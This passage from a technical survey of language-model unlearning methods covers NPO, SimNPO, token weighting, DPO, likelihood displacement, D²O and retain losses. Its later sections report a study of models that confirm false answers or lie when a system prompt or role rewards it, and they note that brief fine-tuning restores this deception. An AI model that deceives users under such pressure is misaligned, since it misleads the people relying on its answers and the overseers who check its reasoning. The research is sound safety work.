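A reasonable starting point is to let the weight halve when the average token's log-probability has fallen by 1. The value is then 1.1 divided by the typical number of tokens in a response, or 0.11 for 10 tokens and 0.0055 for 200. Zhang and colleagues' searches fit this pattern, since the best values for their small classifiers, whose "response" is a single label, were 1 and 10.

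The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much the updates shrink as responses are forgotten. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradients. If the gradients from all the harmful responses shrank at the same rate, AdamW would partly offset this by scaling the updates back up. A retain loss should limit this effect, because its gradient doesn't fade and gradually comes to dominate the update.

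Even with a well-chosen $\beta$, the push weakens as the recorded wording becomes less likely, so it can stop while other harmful answers remain likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that methods based on gradient ascent and NPO still produce "spurious unlearning", in which the model only appears to have forgotten.

### The first experiments, on invented biographies

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark that contains biographies of 200 invented authors but no harmful responses. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on all the questions and answers, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

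The benchmark's main measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a high value means the test detected no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as success. This measure applies the deletion standard, which suits invented biographies better than harmful behaviour.

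On the 1% task, gradient ascent peaked after only six steps and then got rapidly worse, with or without a retain loss. A developer would have to stop at the right step, which varied from run to run with no clear pattern. NPO improved for several epochs (passes through the data) and then stayed level. On the 5% task only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold, and on the 10% task only NPO with a retain loss did. With a heavier retain loss, NPO also passed when the model had to forget 50% and 90% of the authors.

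The retain loss improved forgetting as well as ordinary answers. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the researchers increased the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. In line with this, NPO with a retain loss gave fluent answers with wrong details about the forgotten authors. Wrong details count as forgetting in a biography, but a fluent answer to a request for insults may still be an insult even if its details have changed.

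### Adjusting for length: SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the comparison with the reference model makes NPO forget unevenly. They trained a model on half of a set of invented biographies and then unlearned both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half not used in training and 0.00 on the memorized half. A memorized answer starts with a higher probability, which must drop further, so NPO's weight fades before the answer is as unlikely as the others.

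Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average token instead of the whole response. For a response of $n$ tokens, let $\bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss and its weight are

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}\right), \qquad W = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{2 \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}$$

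In the same experiment, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves. Its advantage was smaller on the standard 5% task, where its forget quality was 0.99 against 0.79 for NPO and the two scored almost the same for general usefulness (0.58 against 0.57). The gap was wider when the task was to forget the Harry Potter books. SimNPO scored 48.3 on the knowledge the model should keep and NPO scored 23.7, while the model had scored 67.0 before unlearning.

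Fan and colleagues also conclude that NPO forgets long responses faster than short ones. On TOFU, its forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. But their rough formula for the number of steps needed to halve the average token's probability supports this only for fairly short responses. The number is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{\beta n} - 1}{\beta n^2}$$

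With $\beta = 0.1$, a 20-token response needs slightly fewer steps than a 10-token one, but a 100-token response needs ten times as many, and a 200-token response about 2,600 times as many. Harmful answers often run to hundreds of tokens, so a model trained with NPO's settings from TOFU might not forget the long ones enough.

SimNPO avoids this problem but has another, because its weight depends on how likely the response is now. In the TOFU experiments, where Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 1.5 and 5.5, the model had memorized the answers and gave their tokens an average probability of about 0.99. With $\beta = 2.5$, the second factor of the weight starts at 0.99 for such an answer, at 0.15 for an ordinary sampled answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, and at practically zero for a borrowed answer at −5. SimNPO would thus barely push down many borrowed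 harmful responses. That may be sensible, since the model would hardly ever give them, but a $\beta$ from TOFU is probably too high for the model's own harmful answers as well.

Other researchers have not always found SimNPO better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, measured how much of the recorded answers could still be extracted from Llama 2, and found that SimNPO left more than NPO on all three TOFU tasks. They also tried both losses on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge where guessing scores 25%. NPO preserved general knowledge but lowered the biology score only from 65% to 53%. SimNPO lowered the biology score to 35% but also reduced the score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 34%. Gradient ascent brought both scores down to the level of guessing.

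### Fading token by token

NPO and SimNPO give every token in a response the same weight. If most of a long answer has become unlikely, that weight is small even for tokens the model would still readily produce. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies the push on each token by $p^\beta$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, so the push fades only when that token becomes unlikely. Yang and colleagues compared weights set per token, per group of tokens, per response and per batch, and found that finer weights generally gave a better balance between forgetting and retention. A higher $\beta$ preserved more of the model but removed less.

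However, the tokens with the highest probabilities are often the least important. Yang and colleagues marked the key words in the TOFU answers by hand, such as the name of a university, and found that these tended to have lower probabilities than the words around them. WGA therefore pushes hardest on predictable words like "the" and "of". Their own method, SatImp, uses the weight

$$p^{\beta_1} (1 - p)^{\beta_2}$$

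which is small for tokens that are almost certain as well as for those already forgotten. With their settings of 5 and 1, it is largest at a probability of about 0.83. On the 10% task with Llama 2, SatImp preserved slightly more of the retained answers than WGA but also left slightly more of the forgotten ones. Both removed far more than NPO.

### Choosing which tokens to forget

A more direct way to spare ordinary words is to identify the tokens that carry the unwanted content. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second model. One version asks ChatGPT to pick out the unwanted words. The other hides each word in turn and has DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted.

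In Zhou and colleagues' TOFU test, NPO reduced a usefulness score from 0.76 to 0.11, and applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced the score by 74%. The general words in the same answers became less likely even though the loss no longer targeted them, presumably because they depend on the same parameters. Zhou and colleagues added a loss that keeps the general words likely. They also replaced NPO with a loss that directly lowers the unwanted token's score, since the token's probability can fall merely because other scores rise. With both changes, the model kept 70% of its usefulness on the 10% task.

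Other methods use the model's own predictions to decide how much each token counts. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, give more weight to positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, because informative words tend to appear there. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) scores each token by how much the model's prediction differs with and without access to the forget set. It then either trains only on tokens that score above a threshold or uses the scores as weights.

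Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, learn the weights during unlearning. Their method, ATWU, counts a token as worth forgetting if the model can forget it without doing worse on the retain set. A small scorer reads the model's internal state at each token and gives a weight between 0 and 1, and the training alternates between updating the scorer and updating the model. The basic forgetting loss for each token is

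$$p^\beta \log p$$

It reaches its minimum of $-1/(e\beta)$ at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. Below that probability, the gradient changes sign and pushes the token's probability back up, so $\beta$ sets a target probability. With $\beta = 0.2$, the target is about 0.7%.

Yüce and colleagues retuned the older methods before comparing them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's invented authors and Phi-3 Mini on ten real public figures from the RWKU benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers, including those to reworded questions. "Forgotten" is the percentage fall in the model's score on what it should forget, and "damage" is the same fall for what it should keep.

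| Method | Invented authors: forgotten | Invented authors: damage | Real people: forgotten | Real people: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 78.0 | 26.1 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 77.3 | 29.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

NPO was better than gradient ascent on the invented authors but worse on the real people, where it removed much less and did slightly more damage. The token-level methods did well on both. Each result comes from a single run, and rankings in this field are fragile. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compared eight methods on TOFU with ten metrics, found that different ways of combining the metrics produced very different rankings.

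Yüce and colleagues also tested the choice of tokens separately from the choice of loss. They gave a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, correct labels for the tokens to forget in TOFU, and scored each method by the amount forgotten minus the damage. Plain gradient ascent on the correct tokens scored 39.5. A loss that fades as the response is forgotten scored 86.2 on the same tokens and 41.5 on all tokens. Correct labels therefore help little if the loss never stops pushing, and a developer who can make only one improvement would do better to start with the loss.

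Token selection also relies on the unwanted content being in particular words. This is true of an author's birthplace and may be true of the quantities in a recipe for a poison, but it is less true of an insult. In "Tell him a wet dog wants its smell back", every word is harmless by itself, and a method that selects a few tokens could pick "dog" and leave the model able to make the same insult with another animal. For such responses, a loss that fades without selecting tokens is safer, with $\beta$ set for the length of the responses and the model's new answers checked regularly.

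## Training on the harmful and the corrected response together

A model's probabilities for all possible responses add up to one, so whatever a harmful response loses, other responses gain. A forgetting loss alone doesn't determine which responses gain it. With corrected triples, a developer can train the model towards the corrected response at the same time, although some of the probability may still go to other responses.

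### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model can answer the request for insults about smelly hair in only four ways. It gives the recorded insult with probability 0.60, a paraphrase of that insult with probability 0.25, a refusal with probability 0.10 and nonsense with probability 0.05. A softmax produces these probabilities from four scores, also called logits. One step of gradient ascent on a response $y$ changes the scores by

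$$\Delta z_y = \eta\,(p_y - 1), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other response } i$$

With a step size of 1, pushing down the insult lowers its score by 0.40 and raises the other scores by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e^{\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the change in score, and divided by the sum of these products. The insult's product is $0.60 \times e^{-0.40} \approx 0.402$ and the sum is 0.886, so its new probability is 0.454.

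| Training step | Insult | Paraphrase | Refusal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Push down the insult | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Push down the nonsense | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Push down the insult and push up the refusal | 0.279 | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.063 |

When a training step lowers the probability of only the recorded insult, the paraphrase gains more than three quarters of the lost probability, because the most likely alternative gets the largest rise in score. The chance of an insult in either wording falls only from 0.85 to 0.82. After three such steps, the recorded insult is down to 0.10 but the paraphrase has risen to 0.71, so a developer who checked only the recorded wording would wrongly think the training had worked.

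Lowering the probability of the nonsense makes the insult more likely. The nonsense had little probability to lose, so most of the probability the insult gains comes from the paraphrase and the refusal. Similarly, lowering the probability of borrowed harmful responses that the model would hardly ever give can strengthen whatever response is already most likely, which may also be harmful.

The last row adds an equal step towards the refusal. The insult's score falls by 1, the refusal's rises by 1, and the other two scores stay the same. The refusal is now the most likely response, although the paraphrase's probability has still risen slightly. After three of these steps, the refusal has a probability of 0.86 and the paraphrase 0.11.

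In a real model, the scores aren't independent, because they depend on the same parameters. Lowering the score of one insult also directly lowers the scores of similar insults, and it can lower the score of a correction that resembles the insult. Real responses also consist of many tokens, with a softmax at each one.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift of probability the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that when training lowers the probability of one label, the most likely of the other labels gains probability, while labels that were already unlikely tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few labels, as pre-trained language models usually do, and strongest when the label being lowered was already unlikely.

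*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the total that the softmax divides by. Pushing down an unlikely response raises this total, which lowers almost every probability, but the dominant response gains enough before the division to offset the increase. In the nonsense row of the table, the total is 1.54. The insult's probability is multiplied by 1.82 before the division, so it rises, while those of the paraphrase and the refusal are multiplied by only 1.28 and 1.11, so they fall.

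Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preferred responses, then ran DPO on the same examples with the rejected responses added. During DPO, the probability of the rejected responses fell, but so did that of the preferred responses and of paraphrases of both. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's top-ranked token at each position of the preferred response. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The top-ranked tokens don't necessarily form a good response, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is why some models start repeating phrases.

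Their remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary DPO in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. With a forget set, however, this would first teach the model harmful answers. Sampling the harmful responses from the model is a safer way to make sure they aren't unlikely.

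A loss that fades during training can still push too hard on responses that were already unlikely before training. NPO starts at full strength on every response, including these. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, reports that DPO's fading is often too weak when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability.

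The effect also occurs in unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. NPO lowered the probability that a small Llama model gave to the recorded answer about the language of one author's books from 0.98 to 0.06. But the model's new answer, "She mainly writes in English", still contained the fact it was supposed to forget. The researchers sampled other answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most likely ones were closest in meaning to the recorded answers, and both gradient ascent and NPO at first made them more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so much that these answers became unlikely too, but under NPO they stayed likely.

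The paper's remedy is to push down the model's own likely answers along with the recorded ones. For a forget set $F$ and a set $\hat{F}$ of confident answers that the model gives to the same prompts, the loss is

$$(1 - \lambda)\, L(F) + \lambda\, L(\hat{F})$$

where $L$ is any forgetting loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A cheaper version spreads the push over the likeliest tokens at each position of the recorded answer. On WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, the version with whole answers brought the biology score down to 26%, about the level of guessing, and left general knowledge at 54%. NPO reached 27% on biology but left general knowledge at only 44%, compared with 58% before unlearning. The gain on TOFU was smaller and in some cases negligible.

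This method needs a safety check on each sampled answer when the prompts are harmful. Once the model starts refusing, its most confident answer may be the refusal, and making that less likely would undo the training.

### DPO and the gap between two responses

A corrected triple has the form that DPO requires, with the correction $y^+$ as the preferred response and the harmful response $y^-$ as the rejected one. DPO came out in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Both assume that each response has a reward $R$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

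$$\sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

RLHF looks for a model with a high average reward that stays close to the reference model. For the best such model, $\pi^*$, the reward can be written in terms of probabilities:

$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss, $\beta \log r_+ - \beta \log r_-$, where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are again the ratios to the reference model. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the recorded preferences, without a reward model. Apart from a constant factor, its gradient is

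$$-\,\sigma(\beta \log r_- - \beta \log r_+)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The factor in front starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the responses widens. Each step pushes the probability of the corrected response up and that of the harmful response down with equal weight, as in the last row of the four-response table.

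The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the corrected response changes relative to that of the harmful one. Suppose a model starts out giving a refusal with probability 0.10 and an insult with probability 0.60. If training raises the refusal to 0.60 and cuts the insult to 0.06, the ratio of refusal to insult grows by a factor of 60. If the refusal instead falls to 0.01 and the insult to 0.001, the ratio grows by the same factor, so the loss is the same. But the model now gives some other response 98.9% of the time, and the loss places no limit on what that response is.

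### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less likely on average even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The researchers could produce this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose the most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

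The explanation lies in the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and early in training its log-probability changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

plus an amount that is the same for every token. If the preferred and rejected words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. As an invented example, suppose one number in the vectors stands for disagreement, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves −0.5, which points towards "Yes".

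For longer responses, the model's internal states matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up these states over the tokens of each response, which gives a vector $S_+$ for the preferred response and $S_-$ for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES, is

$$S_+ \cdot S_- - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 examples, each group with a different score. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the outcome.

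Displacement can make a safe model less safe. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each harmful prompt from models that already refused most such prompts, and used DPO to make the better response more likely. In over 70% of cases, both responses were refusals. Although the training was meant only to teach refusal, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates also fell on the test prompts.

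Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, increased refusals. Adding ordinary training on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

A properly checked corrected triple avoids the worst of this problem because one response is harmful and the other is safe. The problem returns if the correction is only slightly less harmful, and it may also affect light revisions that keep most of the harmful response's wording. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that both responses should come from the same source, because their safest pairs still contrasted the model's safest answer with its least safe one.

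### A forgetting loss with ordinary training on the correction

The alternative to DPO is to give the two responses separate losses:

$$L = L_{\text{fgt}}(x, y^-) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The forgetting loss can be NPO, and the second term is the ordinary training loss on the correction, weighted by $\lambda$. If the refusal's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.01, this training loss rises from 0.5 to 4.6, so the model can no longer get a low loss by making both responses unlikely.

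| Loss | What it constrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting loss alone | The harmful response | Which responses replace it |
| DPO | The gap between the correction and the harmful response | Whether the correction becomes more likely, and all other responses |
| Forgetting loss with training on the correction | Each of the two responses separately | Other harmful answers, except as the correction takes their probability |
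| Training on the correction alone | The correction | The harmful response and its paraphrases, except as the correction takes their probability |

Even separate losses on the harmful and corrected responses can still leave most of the probability on other responses. If each token of a 50-token correction has a probability of 0.9, the whole correction has a probability of only 0.5%. The method therefore relies on training on one refusal to make similar refusals more likely, and on training against one insult to make similar insults less likely. The developer also has to balance the strengths of the two losses. If the forgetting loss is too strong, it damages the model's text, and if it fades too early, the rest of training only teaches the model to copy corrections.

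### The model's own samples as a substitute

A developer may have negative pairs but no corrections, or may not trust the corrections in a public dataset. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that many preferred responses in such datasets were themselves harmful. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), replaces the correction with several responses sampled from the model. With $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the samples, $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for their probability ratios and $r_-$ for the harmful response's ratio, the loss is

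$$L_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log r_i - \alpha \log r_-\right)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two sides. The sum pulls the model towards its own samples, which helps it keep the ability to write. Because the loss uses an average, one bad sample among eleven does limited damage.

Duan and colleagues tested D²O on Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter model, with about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models scored the answers for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to Alpaca's, not counting ties as wins.

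| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Better than Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO with the dataset's preferred responses | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO with the model's own samples as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D²O without the samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D²O without special instructions for sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

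The last row shows that ordinary samples are a poor substitute for a correction. Duan and colleagues sampled most responses with added instructions, including moral ones that told the model to avoid harm. Without these instructions, harmfulness hardly fell, presumably because many of the samples were harmful too. The instructed samples are therefore corrections that the model writes itself. D²O spares people from writing corrections, but it still depends on a model that can behave well when told to.

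D²O also made the answers less helpful, while DPO on the same samples did not. The researchers describe gradient ascent as a case of "catastrophic unlearning", but in their results it left helpfulness and general knowledge almost unchanged. The training was probably too weak to have much effect either way.

### Unlearning a model's own deceptions

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, compared several of these losses on larger and more recent models. They wanted to remove a behaviour that occurs only in some contexts. A model may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally, but confirm a false answer when its system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's message) rewards agreement. They count this as deception because the model's answer contradicts the one it gives in a neutral setting.

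The researchers built the forget set from each model's own failures. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to keep the user happy by agreeing with them. The user asks which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942 and suggests Sydney, and the model agrees. Given only the question, it correctly answers Darwin. The pressured prompt, the Sydney answer and the Darwin answer form a corrected triple in which both responses are on-policy. The researchers kept a case only if the model was right in the neutral setting and deceptive under pressure. Most cases involved flattery like this. The others came from MASK, a benchmark that gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as speaking for a drug company accused of misleading doctors.

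The two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 for short), each have about 32 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. The method produced 2,760 triples for QwQ and 1,359 for R1. Every training run used 500 of them and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The main comparison covers four kinds of training:

- NPO pushes down the deceptive answer, with ordinary training on honest answers to the neutral prompts.
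- DPO favours the honest answer over the deceptive one under pressure.
- Distillation trains the model to respond to the pressured prompt with its own neutral response, including the reasoning.
- PACT, the researchers' own method, adds an acknowledgement of the pressure to that reasoning and trains on harmless uses of system prompts as well.

The first test used 286 new questions for QwQ and 120 for R1. A program flagged false answers, and Claude checked the flags. The second test used system prompts with secrets to keep from the user, such as a surprise party, and the third used simple formatting instructions. The combined score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model stops deceiving and keeps its other abilities.

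| Model | Training | Deceptive | Correct under pressure | Secrets kept, of 30 | Formatting instructions followed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 4.9% | 27 | 94.2% | 0 |
| | NPO | 2.5% | 22.4% | 18 | 96.6% | 0.42 |
| | DPO | 5.5% | 42.3% | Not tested | Not tested | At most 0.58 |
| | Distillation | 0.7% | 75.9% | 2 | 74.8% | 0.32 |
| | PACT | 1.0% | 68.9% | 28 | 93.6% | 0.94 |
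| R1 | None | 50.4% | 6.7% | 28 | 82.4% | 0 |
| | NPO | 25.0% | 19.2% | 25 | 82.6% | 0.32 |
| | DPO | 2.5% | 36.7% | Not tested | Not tested | At most 0.23 |
| | Distillation | 2.5% | 53.3% | 2 | 54.8% | 0.26 |
| | PACT | 2.5% | 45.8% | 25 | 81.4% | 0.86 |

Each row comes from one training seed, so small differences mean little. A second run of distillation gave deception rates of 1.4% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1. Claude's judgements were also not compared with those of people. The large differences between methods are more convincing because most of them appear on both models.

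### Why NPO and DPO fell short

NPO's low deception rate on QwQ is misleading, because only 22% of the model's answers under pressure were correct. Of 25 flagged answers the researchers checked, 20 dropped the false claim but kept the flattering tone, for example by telling the user that their intuition was "so close to the truth". NPO had moved probability to other answers that please the user.

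The usual $\beta$ of 0.1 was also badly suited to responses of about 500 tokens. NPO had almost no effect after step 50, so for the other 450 steps the model was training almost only on the honest answers to neutral prompts. Tang and Khanna then divided the log-probability by the number of tokens and tried other values. With $\beta = 1$, both models produced meaningless text under pressure. With $\beta = 4$, QwQ's deception rate fell to 0.3% and 54% of its answers were correct, but R1 wrote fluent nonsense about correcting its own corrections. The rule of setting $\beta$ to 1.1 divided by the number of tokens corresponds to a value close to 1 here, so long reasoning responses probably need a starting value several times higher.

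DPO removed most of the deception but damaged other abilities. R1's score on a general knowledge test fell by 5.7 percentage points, and QwQ became less accurate even on neutral questions. Two methods that change a model's internal representations did worse. One produced gibberish, and the other raised QwQ's deception rate to 87%.

Adding a per-token NPO term with $\beta = 1$ to distillation made little difference to the deception rate, which was 1.4% on QwQ and 1.7% on R1. Training on the honest response had already removed most of the deception. The models also remained bad at keeping secrets.

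### Why distillation made the models ignore instructions

In distillation, the target response comes from a prompt without the pressuring instruction, so its reasoning never mentions that instruction. Training on these responses taught the models to ignore the system prompt. They revealed or hinted at secrets, and QwQ's obedience to an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Their tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect it because those tests have no system prompt.

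A developer could make the same mistake with harmful requests. If the corrected response to a disguised request is the model's answer to the plain version, training on it may teach the model to ignore context that matters in other requests.

PACT makes two changes. It begins the reasoning with a short passage noting that the system prompt asks for agreement and that agreeing with something false would be dishonest. The original reasoning and honest answer follow. It also trains on the original model's responses to up to 390 harmless system prompts, which ask for particular formats, characters or secrecy. With $c$ for the pressuring context, $a$ for the acknowledgement, $t$ for the honest reasoning and $y^+$ for the honest answer, the loss for one example of each kind is

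$$L_{\text{PACT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a, t, y^+ \mid x, c) - \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

where $x'$ is a harmless prompt with its system instructions and $y'$ is the original model's response.

With the acknowledgement alone, QwQ kept 9 secrets and R1 kept 6. With the harmless system prompts alone, the models kept 26 and 24, and followed formatting instructions about as well as before. The harmless system prompts therefore account for most of the difference a user would notice.

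The acknowledgement mainly affects the reasoning. Under pressure, 34% of QwQ's reasoning texts mentioned the user after distillation, compared with 99.4% after PACT. This difference matters to anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of pressure. But a text counted as mentioning the user whenever it contained the word "user", which PACT's acknowledgements teach the model to write. Tang and Khanna did not test whether a monitor could detect the pressure as well as before.

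PACT also made the models less likely to accept a user's suggestion when it was correct. On questions that QwQ couldn't answer alone, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30%, and its agreement with false ones fell from 58% to 4%. Since the model can't tell the two apart, this tradeoff seems reasonable for an assistant that should not confirm guesses.

For reasoning models, the correction should include reasoning in the model's own words. Training on reference answers without any reasoning reduced deception, but it also taught the models to skip their reasoning on other tasks. QwQ's score on a test of school mathematics dropped from 94% to 37%.

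The improvement extended beyond the wording used in training. The researchers tested this with distillation, which trains towards the same answers as PACT. In three-turn conversations where the user kept pressing, distillation reduced the deception rate from 76.6% to 3.0% on QwQ and from 53.8% to 10.2% on R1. It reduced lying by only about half on new MASK questions where a role gave the model a reason to misstate facts.

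### Ten steps bring the deception back

Tang and Khanna next trained the models briefly on deceptive answers, as someone could do after downloading the weights. Ten training steps with one example each restored most of the deception. The table shows the share of answers that the program flagged as false. Without any unlearning, that share was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1.

| Model | Earlier training | Before the ten steps | After ten forget-set examples | After ten examples with new questions |
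|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| | PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1 | Distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| | PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The same ten forget-set examples had less effect on the original models. On questions where these models had resisted the pressure, the examples made QwQ deceptive in 44% of cases and R1 in 31%. The difference suggests that unlearning had hidden the behaviour without fully removing it. Harmless training didn't bring it back. After 100 steps on honest answers, the distilled models were deceptive in 2.2% and 5.8% of cases.

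The NPO term, which had added little to distillation, did help here. After ten examples with new questions, the flagged share was 2.9% on QwQ and 7.8% on R1, rising to 19% and 49.5% after 25. Tang and Khanna also tried simulating the attack during unlearning, which protected against ten examples about as well but took ten times as much computation per step. After 25 examples with new questions, the flagged share with this method was 67% on QwQ and 33% on R1. Both defences made the models worse at following system prompts, and the researchers have not yet combined either with PACT.

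## Keeping ordinary behaviour unchanged

A forgetting loss also damages ordinary answers. According to *SHRED* (2026), models that train only to forget can lose the structure of their language or refuse far too often. The retain term limits this damage:

$$L = L_{\text{fgt}} + \lambda L_{\text{ret}}$$

The developer has to choose the form of $L_{\text{ret}}$, the examples it covers and its weight $\lambda$.

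### Two kinds of retain loss

The simpler kind is ordinary training on the answers in the retain set $N$, also called cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = -\sum_{(x, y) \in N} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The other kind is the KL divergence that Yao and colleagues use, which compares the model's whole prediction with the reference model's. At one position in an answer, let $p_{\text{ref}}(v)$ and $p_\theta(v)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to token $v$. The divergence at that position is

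$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Suppose an answer to "How often should I wash my hair?" can start with only two tokens. The reference model gives "Every" a probability of 0.7 and "Twice" 0.3, and the recorded answer starts with "Every". The table shows the losses as the model becomes more certain of "Every". Reverse KL is the same formula with the two models swapped.

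| Model's probability for "Every" | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.15 | 0.356 |

Training with cross-entropy pushes the model towards never starting with "Twice", even though the original model did so three times in ten. The KL loss is lowest when the model's output probabilities match the original's.

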